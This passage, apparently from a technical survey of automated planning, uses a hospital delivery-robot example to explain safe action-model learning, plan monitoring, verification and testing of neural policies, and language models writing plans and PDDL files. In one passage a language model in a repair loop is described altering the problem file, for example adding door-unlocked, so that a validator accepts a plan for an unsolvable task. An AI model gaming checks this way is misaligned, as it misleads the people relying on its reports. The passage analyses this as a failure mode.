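3. The plan thus passes through the same states in reality as in the model, one action after another, and ends in a goal state.

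The second step is why conditions such as "the door must be locked" are kept for load, even though they look absurd to a person. Nobody has recorded the robot loading with the door unlocked, so the recordings can't rule out that loading locks an unlocked door.

The drawback is that some solvable tasks become unsolvable. On a day when somebody has already unlocked the service door, load is not applicable in the learned model, because its precondition requires the door to be locked. Neither drive is applicable without medicine, so the planner reports that no delivery is possible, although the plan load, go-door, unload would work. A single recording from such a day would remove the condition and make the task solvable.

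Safety does not depend on the number of recordings. With none at all, the learned model has no usable actions, which is perfectly safe and of no use. More recordings make it less restrictive, and Stern and Juba show that the number needed to solve most tasks scales gracefully. A standard argument from learning theory gives an idea of the numbers. Each of $|A|$ actions has $2|V|$ conceivable preconditions, since each of the $|V|$ facts could have to be true or false, so there are $2^{2|V||A|}$ conceivable sets of preconditions for the whole model. Call a set bad if it would wrongly reject more than a share $\varepsilon$ of successful executions. The probability that a particular bad set rejects none of $m$ independent recordings is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Some bad set is therefore left over with probability at most $\delta$ if

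$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left( 2\,|V|\,|A| \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} \right)$$

For the robot's five facts and five actions, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 377 recordings. With that many, the hospital can be 95% sure that the learned model allows at least 90% of the deliveries that people would carry out successfully. For 100 facts and 100 actions, the formula gives about 139,000 recordings. These numbers cover the worst case, so a few well-chosen recordings may work as well. The formula assumes that future tasks come from the same mix as the recorded ones. If the hospital starts sending the robot on different errands, the robot's plans will still be safe, but it may find far fewer of them.

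The safety guarantee holds only if the recordings show every fact correctly before and after each action, each action has a single outcome, and its preconditions are a list of facts that must all hold. Most importantly, the facts must be sufficient to describe when the action works. The corridor was clear in every recorded drive, and the method would have kept that as a precondition if the recordings had a fact for it. Because they don't, the learned model sends the robot into the parked bed, just as the handwritten one does.

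Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) learns action schemas, so the program can use a recorded drive between two rooms to learn something about drives between all the others. *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023) handles quantities such as a battery's charge. If the robot has managed a drive with the battery at 40% and at 90%, the learned model also allows it at 60%, because a set of linear inequalities that holds at two points also holds everywhere between them. It does not allow the drive at 30%. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) deals with recordings in which some facts are missing.

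If a nurse happened to be present at every recorded delivery, safe learning produces a model that requires one, and the robot won't set off until it has a way to get one. Nguyen's robust planner sends the robot anyway, with a 3/4 probability of success. Robust planning is probably better for a routine delivery, since a failed attempt wastes a few minutes, but the hospital might prefer safe learning for a drug that spoils outside the pharmacy's refrigerator.

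### Watching the plan while it runs

Whichever model the plan came from, the robot can check during the delivery whether the rest of the plan will still work. To know what to check, it works backwards from the goal. If a set of facts $C$ has to hold after action $a$, then before $a$ the robot needs

$$(C \setminus add(a)) \cup pre(a)$$

provided that $a$ doesn't delete anything in $C$. Planners call this step regression. Regressing the goal through load, go-corridor, unload gives a condition for each moment of the delivery:

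| Moment | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Before load | at-pharmacy |
| After load | at-pharmacy, has-medicine |
| After go-corridor | at-ward, has-medicine |
| After unload | delivered |

According to the model, the remaining actions reach the goal if and only if the condition holds. If it doesn't, the robot should plan again from its current state.

Checking only the preconditions of the next action would miss some failures. Suppose somebody takes the medicine off the tray after load. The next action, go-corridor, needs only at-pharmacy, so the robot would drive off empty and reach the dead end at the ward. The regressed condition includes has-medicine, so it fails while the robot is still at the pharmacy, where a new plan can begin with load again.

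The condition also leaves out everything the rest of the plan doesn't need, so harmless surprises don't interrupt the delivery. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson used the same idea in 1972 in the program that carried out plans for Shakey, an early mobile robot. The program looked for the latest point in the plan whose condition held, so it could skip actions that a lucky accident had made unnecessary and repeat actions that had failed.

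The condition does not account for cost. If somebody unlocks the service door after load, the condition still holds, so the robot takes the corridor at a remaining cost of 5, even though the route through the service door has a cost of 3. In *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, Fritz and McIlraith (2007) extend regression to costs, so that the robot also detects when another plan now has a lower cost.

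Monitoring also lets the robot learn about the gaps in its model. Weber and Bryce's agent, Goalie, makes plans with DeFault and compares the states before and after each action. It assumes that a failed action changes nothing. Suppose the robot tries unload without a nurse and the medicine stays on the tray. If the nurse's presence was the only possible precondition that was false, Goalie concludes that unload needs a nurse, and the new plan is call-nurse, unload. If two possible preconditions had been false, Goalie could conclude only that at least one of them is real. If unload had succeeded without a nurse, Goalie would have permanently ruled out that requirement.

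In Weber and Bryce's simulations, Goalie tended to fail and replan less often with robust plans than with plans that ignored the gaps in the model, and it needed fewer actions on the longer tasks. However, robust plans take so long to compute that in many of the harder cases, ignoring the gaps and replanning after failures was up to ten times faster overall. Accepting more failures for that speed makes sense in a simulator, but Goalie can learn about doubtful actions only by trying them, and in a hospital some of those attempts could strand the medicine.

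This kind of monitoring also detects the parked bed too late. After load, the robot is at the pharmacy with the medicine, so the condition holds and it sets off. It detects a problem only when at-ward fails to become true. By then it is in the corridor, at neither the pharmacy nor the ward, and none of the five actions in the model is applicable. The planner correctly reports that the new task is unsolvable, and someone has to move the bed.

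## Testing and verifying learned policies

When something unexpected happens during a delivery, a robot that follows a plan may have to stop while the planner searches again. A policy avoids this wait because it already has an action for every state. For the medicine robot, which can reach only ten states, a policy can be a short table. In larger tasks the table would be too long, so researchers train a neural network that takes the state as input and has one output per action. The robot carries out the action with the highest output.

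With a learned policy, one pass through the network replaces a search. Some networks also work on tasks of any size. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) studies ASNets, networks that learn a policy for a whole domain. A hospital could train one on small wards and use it on large ones. However, ASNets are slow enough that running them was a major bottleneck in the paper's tests.

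A learned policy is harder for the hospital to check before the robot moves than a plan is. The plan load, go-corridor, unload has three steps, and a validator can replay them. A network with five inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and five outputs has 4,869 adjustable numbers, and none of them stands for "load first". If every action has one outcome and the initial state is known, an engineer can still run the policy in the model, record the actions and validate them as a plan. But if a run has 20 actions and each can turn out in two ways, over a million runs are possible from a single initial state. A claim that the policy is safe covers all of them, much as a claim that a task is unsolvable covers every possible plan.

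### Verification with groups of states

Suppose the unsafe states are the robot's two dead ends, where it has reached the ward without the medicine. Each delivery starts with the robot empty at the pharmacy, and the service door may be locked or unlocked. The trained policy loads the medicine, takes the service door if it is unlocked and the corridor otherwise, and then unloads.

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, prove such policies safe without visiting every state. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the part that people previously did by hand, which was choosing the predicates. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on a state. The full method has four steps:

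1. Put all states that give the same answers to the predicates into one group.
2. For each pair of groups and each action, ask a solver whether the first group contains a state in which the policy chooses that action and the action leads to the second group. If so, draw an arrow.
3. Search for a path of arrows from a group with an initial state to a group with an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
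4. If there is a path, try to follow it with real states. If that works, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, add predicates that rule the path out, and repeat.

The example starts with the predicates at-ward and delivered. The first group contains all states in which both are false, whether or not the robot has medicine. In one of these states, {at-pharmacy, has-medicine}, the policy chooses go-corridor, so an arrow leads from the first group to the group where the robot is at the ward and has delivered nothing. That group includes the unsafe state {at-ward}, so the search finds a path to an unsafe state.

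The path is not real, because a delivery starts in {at-pharmacy} and the policy chooses load there, not go-corridor, which would lead to {at-ward}. The method compares this state with {at-pharmacy, has-medicine}, where the policy chooses go-corridor. The two states differ only in has-medicine, which becomes the third predicate. Now every arrow from the initial group leads to states with medicine on board, and from there the robot reaches the ward with it. No path leads to an unsafe state, so the policy is safe whether or not the door is locked, even though none of the predicates describes the door.

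The result is a proof because every real step of the policy has a matching arrow. The groups the search reaches form a closed set, as in the certificates of unsolvability, but this set only has to be closed under the actions the policy chooses.

### Small networks, long proofs

The second step takes the most work. The networks in these experiments use rectified linear units, neurons that output $\max(x, 0)$. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and two layers of 64 neurons have up to $2^{128}$ combinations of cases. To save time, Vinzent and colleagues first let the state variables take fractional values, which allows them to use Marabou, a solver specialised in neural networks. If this easier problem has no solution, there is no arrow. If Marabou returns a fractional value for a variable, such as 2.5, the program runs it again with the variable limited to at most 2, and again with it limited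 to at least 3.

The 2023 experiments covered 27 policies for stacking blocks, solving sliding-tile puzzles and driving a truck over a weak bridge. In the block and tile tasks, a move could fail. Each network had two hidden layers, and each run had a limit of 12 hours:

| Neurons per layer | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

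The main variant of the method took 9 seconds for its fastest proof with four blocks and 16 neurons per layer. It took about eight hours with eight blocks, and never finished with eight blocks and larger networks. Vinzent and colleagues put the current limit at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv found unsafe runs, sometimes faster than this method, but did not prove any of the policies safe.

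A fixed policy can also make verification easier. In 2022 experiments, with enough predicates, checking a policy was sometimes faster than checking the same task with all actions allowed, because the policy reached far fewer states. But these networks are tiny, and the proofs cover only safety from the stated initial states. A policy can pass the check even if it chooses unload at the pharmacy, where unload is not applicable, and so stops there without delivering anything.

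Checks of single decisions are more mature, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). They test whether a network ever chooses a forbidden action in a given set of states, and need no model of what the actions do. In the worst case, the time exact methods take grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods take a range of values for each input and calculate a range for each output. These ranges can be too wide, so the method may fail to prove a true property, but any property it does prove is true. A single-decision check is enough for the robot, because it can't strand itself if the policy never chooses to drive without medicine on board. In tasks where danger builds up over several steps that each look harmless, somebody first has to find a single-step rule that prevents it.

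### Telling faults from bad luck

Testing works with networks of any size because it only requires running them, but the results are hard to judge. If a test starts the robot at the ward without medicine, for example, no policy can deliver any. A failure reveals a flaw in the policy only if another policy could have done better from the same state. Checking this directly requires solving the planning problem, which the network was meant to make unnecessary.

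A test needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a result is wrong. Programmers who don't know a program's correct output can sometimes compare two of its outputs instead, which is called metamorphic testing. For example, if a program gives different answers for $a + b$ and $b + a$, programmers can tell that it has an error without knowing the correct sum.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, apply the idea to policies by making a state easier and checking that the policy does no worse. Let $P(\pi, s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from state $s$, and $P^*(s)$ the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If $t$ is at least as easy as $s$, then $P^*(t) \le P^*(s)$. If the policy nevertheless fails more often from $t$, then

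$$P(\pi, t) > P(\pi, s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t)$$

so some other policy does better from $t$, and the failure is a fault.

Unlocking the service door never makes the robot's task harder. Suppose a policy delivers the medicine when the door is locked, but when it is unlocked, the robot drives straight through without loading the medicine. The oracle reports a fault without computing a plan. If the policy failed to load the medicine in both cases, the oracle would report nothing, because it only detects differences between the two outcomes.

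Eniser and his colleagues tested policies for three simulated games: driving on a two-lane highway, landing a spacecraft on the moon and walking on two legs. Their program collects test states through random walks, then makes each state harder or easier, for example by adding or removing a car. The highway game was simple enough to compute the correct verdicts and compare them with the oracle's. The oracle found 553 of 589 faulty states on average. It estimated each failure probability from 50 runs, so some small differences could be due to chance.

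A faster version keeps the random events fixed and compares single runs. It found 71 of 80 faults in Highway, 59 faults in the moon landing and 13 in the walking game. Counting every crash as a fault would have been misleading, because at least half of the crashes in the moon landing were unavoidable.

The number of faults found in a policy is a poor measure of its quality because it also depends on how the testing program chooses its test states. The count for the same moon-landing policy rose from 59 to 336 when the program stopped requiring test states to differ from one another by a minimum amount.

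### Oracles that also detect detours

Eniser and colleagues decided by hand what makes a state easier. In classical planning, Eisenhut and colleagues derive this from the task automatically, and also calculate by how much. Let $h^*(s)$ be the lowest cost of reaching the goal from $s$, and $c_\pi(s)$ the cost of the policy's plan. Their program computes a function $D$ with

$$D(s,t) \le h^*(s) - h^*(t)$$

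and reports a fault in $t$ if $c_\pi(s) - c_\pi(t) < D(s,t)$. The policy's plan from $t$ then costs more than $c_\pi(s) - D(s,t)$, which is at least $h^*(t)$, so a cheaper plan exists.

The robot's delivery has a minimum cost of 6 with the door locked and 4 with it unlocked, so $D$ can be as high as 2. A policy that always takes the corridor has a cost of 6 in both cases. The difference of 0 is less than 2, so the oracle reports that the policy fails to use the unlocked door. The earlier oracle would have missed this, since the policy does no worse in the easier state.

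Eisenhut and his colleagues tested ASNet policies in nine domains, using only tasks the policy could solve from the initial state. Their best oracle combines these comparisons with a search for lower-cost plans. It found faults in 5% of the test states in Floortile, where robots paint tiles, and in 84% in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms. These percentages don't show how serious the faults are, because a plan with a cost of 7 instead of 6 counts as much as one that never reaches the goal. Even the best oracle misses many faults. In Blocksworld it flagged 35% of the test states, while all the oracles together flagged 69%.

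The same kind of comparison works for household robots in simulation, some of which use language models to choose their actions. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), one agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when the testers added a stop on the way. Adding a stop can't shorten the best route, so the first route was wasteful. On average across four planners, 31.9% of such comparisons exposed a wasteful plan.

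### What a clean test run is worth

If a policy fails with probability $p$ on a random delivery, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is about 5%. After 300 deliveries without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the tests have the same mix of situations as real deliveries.

Such a test can easily miss rare situations. Suppose somebody leaves the service door unlocked before one delivery in a thousand. A policy that always fails in that case still has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests. Test programs therefore deliberately look for unusual states. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler et al., 2024) steers the random walks towards states where the policy is likely to do badly. This finds more faults per hour, but the 1% figure no longer applies, because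 the test states don't resemble an ordinary week at the hospital.

The oracle also limits what testing can show. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, points out that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A policy can pass every comparison and still be wrong in all the states compared.

Only verification can support the claim that the robot never strands itself, whatever the state of the door. But verification by predicate abstraction needs access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*. Testing by Eniser's method needs only a simulator and the network's outputs. If the network is too large to verify or the supplier keeps it secret, the hospital has to settle for a failure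 rate measured by testing.

### Retraining and overriding

Engineers can use a fault found in testing to retrain the policy. For the robot, the engineer would start more training runs with the door unlocked. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) reports that the original evaluation of MDPFuzz, a program that generates tests for learned policies, included retraining. But retraining changes numbers that affect the network's choices in every state, so the repaired policy may load correctly with the door open and fail somewhere it used to succeed. The engineer has to repeat earlier tests and proofs because they apply to the old network.

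It also helps to know which decision to correct. In the robot's failed delivery, the mistake is driving off empty, and failure is unavoidable after that. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) combines safety tests with fault analysis for tasks where actions can have several outcomes.

An override replaces the network's choice in certain states without changing the network. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) expresses domain knowledge as relations between states and actions, and uses these relations to evaluate and improve policies. For example, if the robot should load when the door is locked, it should also load when the door is unlocked. A rule based on this relation makes the robot load first in both cases. A wrong rule does harm because it overrides good choices as well as bad ones.

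Overrides can also make a policy harder to verify. A common one selects the applicable action with the highest network output. Vinzent and colleagues' method could in principle include this, but they left it out because it would make the solver queries substantially more complex.

When the model is deterministic, a validator can be used to decide when to override a learned policy. Before a hospital delivery robot moves, a program runs the policy in the model from the current state and has the validator replay the resulting actions. If the plan is invalid, a planner takes over and searches for a valid one, so a faulty policy doesn't strand the robot at the ward. An ordinary delivery needs three passes through the network and a three-step replay.

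## Language models as planners and as writers of domain models

Engineers have to train a policy for the kind of task it will face. A large language model, a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text, can read the robot's two PDDL files and write a plan without being trained for that kind of task. It can also write the PDDL files from a nurse's description in ordinary English, which no classical planner can do. A validator catches errors in the language model's plans, but does not check whether the PDDL files describe the task correctly.

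### Writing plans directly

Until about 2024, most studies found that language models could not plan reliably. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but can propose plans for a separate program to check. The test tasks were small. In PlanBench, a widely used collection, the Blocksworld tasks involve restacking at most five blocks, and the best plans have at most 16 steps. When researchers replaced the names in such tasks with meaningless ones, language models solved almost none of them.

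Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026) that this has changed. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains, 360 in all, to reduce the chance that a language model had seen them in training. Some tasks have as many as 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model received the domain file, the problem file, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second round, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

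| System | Tasks solved | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar are strong baselines, since each won a track of the 2023 planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro led by only 11 tasks with a single attempt per task, so another run might reverse the result. Performance also differed widely between domains, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu each ahead in four. In Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches to children with allergies, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 23. In Rovers, where vehicles collect samples on another planet, Gemini 3.1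 Pro solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31.

Replacing names with random ones does not affect a classical planner, which treats go-door as an arbitrary label. A language model, however, loses the name's hint that doors can be locked. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with random names, but it used many more tokens (words or parts of words) to reason about the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

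The model's written reasoning also shows that in four of the eight domains it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, for example Sokoban from the way boxes move on a grid. In the other four, which it never recognised, it still solved 134 of the 141 tasks it had solved with the original names, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its score.

The language models need far more hardware than classical planners, which typically solve such tasks within seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. The tests accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be optimal. They did not test tasks with durations or numeric quantities.

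### Conflicting results on other language models

Results for models newer than GPT-5 are much less favourable. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 6% of Blocksworld tasks with disguised names, Claude 4.6 solved 61% and GLM-5 solved 82%. In a parcel delivery domain, Claude 4.6 solved 56%, GPT-5.2 42% and GLM-5 23%. A language model's score in one domain is therefore a poor guide to its score in another.

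In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49% of the tasks in four PlanBench domains, while Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97%. These figures are less reliable than those of Corrêa and colleagues because another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the plans by comparing them with reference answers. La Malfa and colleagues warn that such judges are brittle. On a set of trip-planning questions, GPT-5.4 scored 5% and Gemini 3 Flash 98%. The grading or the format of the answers may partly explain such a wide gap.

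The effect of names is larger in Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They replaced a growing share of the names in 40 small Blocksworld tasks with meaningless ones, which leaves the best plans unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all names replaced. They tested only Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the two results don't contradict each other. With only 40 tasks, the estimates are imprecise, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

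Qwen never declined to answer, no matter how many names were meaningless. The additional failures were all plans with malformed or inapplicable actions, so a user without a validator would have received a plan every time.

### Propose, check and try again

Plans from a high-scoring language model still need a validator. The scores themselves depend on one, since Corrêa and colleagues counted only plans that VAL had accepted. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 tasks and none for the other 115, and its output comes with no guarantee that would let a user tell the successes from the failures.

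A language model is also not guaranteed to find a plan when one exists, so if it writes that no delivery is possible, the hospital has little evidence that this is true. A classical planner that has exhausted its search has ruled out every plan, provided it has no bugs. In principle, a language model could also write an unsolvability certificate, which an independent checker would check like any other.

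Kambhampati and colleagues recommend combining language models with external verifiers that are sound, meaning that they never accept an invalid plan. For a classical task, the loop works like this:

1. The language model reads the task and proposes a plan.
2. A validator replays the plan. If the plan is valid, the loop ends and returns it.
3. If not, the validator reports the first error. The language model receives the report and proposes another plan, up to a fixed number of attempts.

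Suppose a language model first generates the plan load, go-door, unload. The validator reports that go-door is not applicable because door-unlocked is false. The model then generates load, open-door, go-door, unload, which is valid, so the loop ends. The loop does not check whether a better plan exists.

Every plan that the loop returns is valid in the domain model, and this would be true even if the language model guessed at random. A poor language model only makes it less likely that the loop returns a plan at all. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of a valid plan within $k$ attempts would be

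$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.4$ and five attempts, this is 92%. Real attempts are not independent, because a language model that has misunderstood the task tends to repeat its mistake. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), language models had to correct PDDL files, and two of the weaker ones kept trying the same rejected correction until they ran out of attempts.

A classical planner can take over when the language model runs out of attempts. Debnath and colleagues tested a different approach, in which a program sends the language model the tasks that look easy and sends a classical planner the rest. When the program judged difficulty only from the structure of the task, the combination solved at most 73% of the tasks in any domain. The planner alone solved all of them, because the researchers had chosen tasks it could solve. The combination did so badly because the planner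 was not given the tasks that the language model failed. If a validator checked the language model's plans, the planner would receive every task with an invalid plan, and a wrong guess about difficulty would only add time.

### PDDL that parses and PDDL that is right

A nurse who needs a delivery is unlikely to write a problem file, but she can describe what she wants. A language model can then translate her description into PDDL, and a classical planner can find a plan. The planner's guarantees still hold, but only relative to the files that the language model wrote.

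Combining a language model with a planner can help a great deal. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's results in the four PlanBench domains rose to between 90% and 100% when it used PDDL and a planner. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing, since it already solved about 97% without a planner. Jiang and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write problem files for a planner. Together, the model and planner solved 78% to 99% of the tasks in three domains, more than any of the six larger language models that planned directly, although the smaller model had trained on two of these domains.

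A file can be free of syntax errors and still describe a task the planner cannot solve. Before this training, 76% of the small language model's files were syntactically valid, but the planner could solve only 10% of those, even though every original task had a solution. A typical file left out the road between two places, so no truck could move. After the training, 86% of the files were valid, and the planner could solve 80% of those.

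Even a solvable problem file may describe the wrong task. To detect this, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model's problem file with a correct one. It turns both files into graphs of objects and facts, adds the facts that each goal implies, and checks whether the graphs have the same structure. Suppose one file gives the robot's goal as {delivered} and another as {delivered, at-ward}. The two files describe the same task, because the robot can deliver only at the ward and never leaves it. A line-by-line comparison would still report a difference, whereas adding at-ward to the first goal makes the two goals match.

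Planetarium contains 145,918 problem files with descriptions, and they were very hard for language models of 2024. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report in their systematic review, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct. They call specification the bottleneck for checking what language models do, but rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims.

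Current language models do much better on simple domains. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave language models a correct domain file, asked them to write the problem file from a description, and allowed up to two rounds of corrections. GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, wrote files that a planner could solve for 65% of the Planetarium tasks, but only 27% of its files had the right meaning. In three simple domains, between 93% and 100% of the files written by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had the right meaning.

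Files for tasks with durations or numeric quantities are harder to judge. For these tasks, 93% to 100% of the two stronger language models' files passed every check that didn't need a correct file for comparison, but only 7% to 25% matched the correct file. The comparison was stricter than Planetarium's, allowing only the names of objects to differ and requiring the same facts, goals and quantities. A file can fail it and still have the right meaning, as several of GPT-5.5's files did in the simple domains. The true error rate in the harder domains is therefore unknown, and probably well below the mismatch rate.

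Some mismatches are real mistakes, such as a missing instruction to minimise cost. If the robot's problem file lacked that line, a planner could return the service-door plan at a cost of 9, and VAL would accept it.

The descriptions in these tests were also already close to PDDL, which makes translation easier. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Balyo and colleagues, who work at the company Filuta AI, attribute some of the failures to ambiguous wording. The test covered only goals, and even the best model would still give a busy ward one wrong goal in every 25.

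### A lock that is missing from the file

Writing the domain file as well gives a language model more ways to go wrong. Suppose an engineer describes the hospital and mentions that the service door is locked until someone opens it. The language model writes all five actions, but leaves door-unlocked out of the preconditions of go-door, as the forgetful author did in the earlier example. Every formal check now succeeds:

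| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Parser | The files are well formed. |
| Planner | The best plan is load, go-door, unload, at a cost of 4. |
| Validator | The plan is valid. |
| Optimality certificate | No plan costs less than 4. |

All four results are correct for the files, but in the hospital the robot stops at the locked door. The same thing happens if the domain file is correct but the language model adds door-unlocked to the initial state.

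Laule and colleagues measured how often plans fail in this way. Their system, PDDLCoder, lets a language model write both files, run a syntax checker and a planner, and revise the files repeatedly, within a limit. The description names the actions but not their preconditions or effects. A simulator then carries out the plan under the true rules, which the language model is not given, so the simulator stands in for the hospital.

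The test set had 106 tasks in four domains, one of them new, so the language model could not have memorised its PDDL. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder produced a working plan for 95 tasks and no plan for 2. For the other 9, the planner found a plan that was valid in the PDDL files but failed in the simulator. These were about one in twelve of the 104 plans found. Errors in the PDDL may not explain all 9 failures, because a language model also translated each plan into the simulator's format, and in a separate test this step spoiled about 2% of correct plans.

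The same language model solved 79 of the tasks when it wrote the plans directly, while two earlier systems for writing PDDL solved 48 and 37. Adding a planner therefore does not guarantee better results if the language model often writes faulty PDDL files.

### What each remedy can catch

Different errors in the robot's files call for different checks. The problem file might omit at-pharmacy from the initial state, leaving the robot with no location and unable to act. The condition on the door might be missing. Or the nurse might ask someone to "send the robot up with the medicine", and the language model might write the goal as at-ward instead of delivered. The best plan for that goal is go-corridor, which takes the robot to the ward without the medicine.

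| Remedy | at-pharmacy missing | Door condition missing | Goal is at-ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner feedback | Caught, because no plan exists | Missed | Missed |
| Example plans | Caught by a plan that should work | Caught only by a plan that should fail | Caught only by a plan that should fail |
| Second language model | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
| Review of the plan by the nurse | Possibly missed, because she has no plan to look at | Caught if she knows the door is locked | Caught if she notices that load is missing |

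Planner feedback works well for files that are too restrictive. If a road is missing from a delivery task, the planner reports that the task is unsolvable, and the language model can add the road. A file that is too permissive doesn't stop the planner from finding a plan, so the planner reports no error.

The feedback can even introduce such errors. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, describe a loop that revises the files until

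$$V(D, P, \rho) = \text{valid}$$

where $V$ is the validator, $D$ the domain file, $P$ the problem file and $\rho$ the plan. The language model wrote both $D$ and $P$, and the original description does not appear in the condition. Suppose the corridor is closed for cleaning and nobody on duty has the key to the service door. The planner correctly reports that no delivery is possible. If the language model responds by adding door-unlocked to the initial state, the planner finds a plan, the validator accepts it and the loop ends. Rosa and colleagues' instructions for corrections ask for a file that is both faithful to the description and "solvable by a planner". For this task, no file can be both.

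As with repair from example plans, tests catch permissive files only if the tests include plans that should fail, such as load, go-door, unload. Oswald, Oblinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, give the language model feedback from example plans and from landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a task must include. If the corridor is closed but someone can unlock the service door, open-door is a landmark, so a domain file that allows a plan without it must be wrong.

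The language model that wrote the files should not also write these tests. If it left the lock out of go-door, it may well leave it out of the tests too, and the files would then pass despite the error.

A second language model can compare the files with the description, which no planner or validator does. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of one such model's verdicts by hand. It had accepted 12 files, 3 of them unfaithful to the description, and rejected 12, 8 of them faithful. Thus 13 of the 24 verdicts were right, which is little better than chance, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

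False alarms also introduce errors, because the language model then changes a file that was already correct. In three domains, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% over the rounds of correction.

Laule and colleagues had more success with a critic that is given the description and the plan but not the PDDL. In their new domain, a robot arm sorts rings on pegs, and the PDDL files often allowed the arm to pull a ring out from underneath another. This mistake is easier to notice in the plan than in a list of preconditions. Removing the critic raised the number of plans that failed in the simulator from 9 to 28 and lowered the number that worked from 95 to 73. The benefit depends on the language model, however. With Gemma 4, a smaller model, the critic often missed faults, and 31 plans failed.

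The nurse is the best judge of the goal, since only she knows what she meant. She doesn't need to read PDDL to check it, because La Malfa and colleagues' system translates the final plan into ordinary language. If the plan reads "drive along the corridor to the ward", she can see that nobody has loaded the medicine. But the plan lists only actions, so she will notice a missing precondition only if she knows enough about the hospital. A nurse who wrongly believes that the service door is unlocked would approve the plan load, go-door, unload, because the faulty file is consistent with her mistaken belief.

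## Answering "why this plan and not another?"

A nurse who reads the plan "load, go-corridor, unload" can see what the robot will do, but not why it avoids the service door. Before she overrides the plan, she needs to know whether the robot could use that door and how that route compares with the corridor.

### What users ask

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions that users may have about a planner's behaviour. For the robot, they could look like this:

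| Question | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
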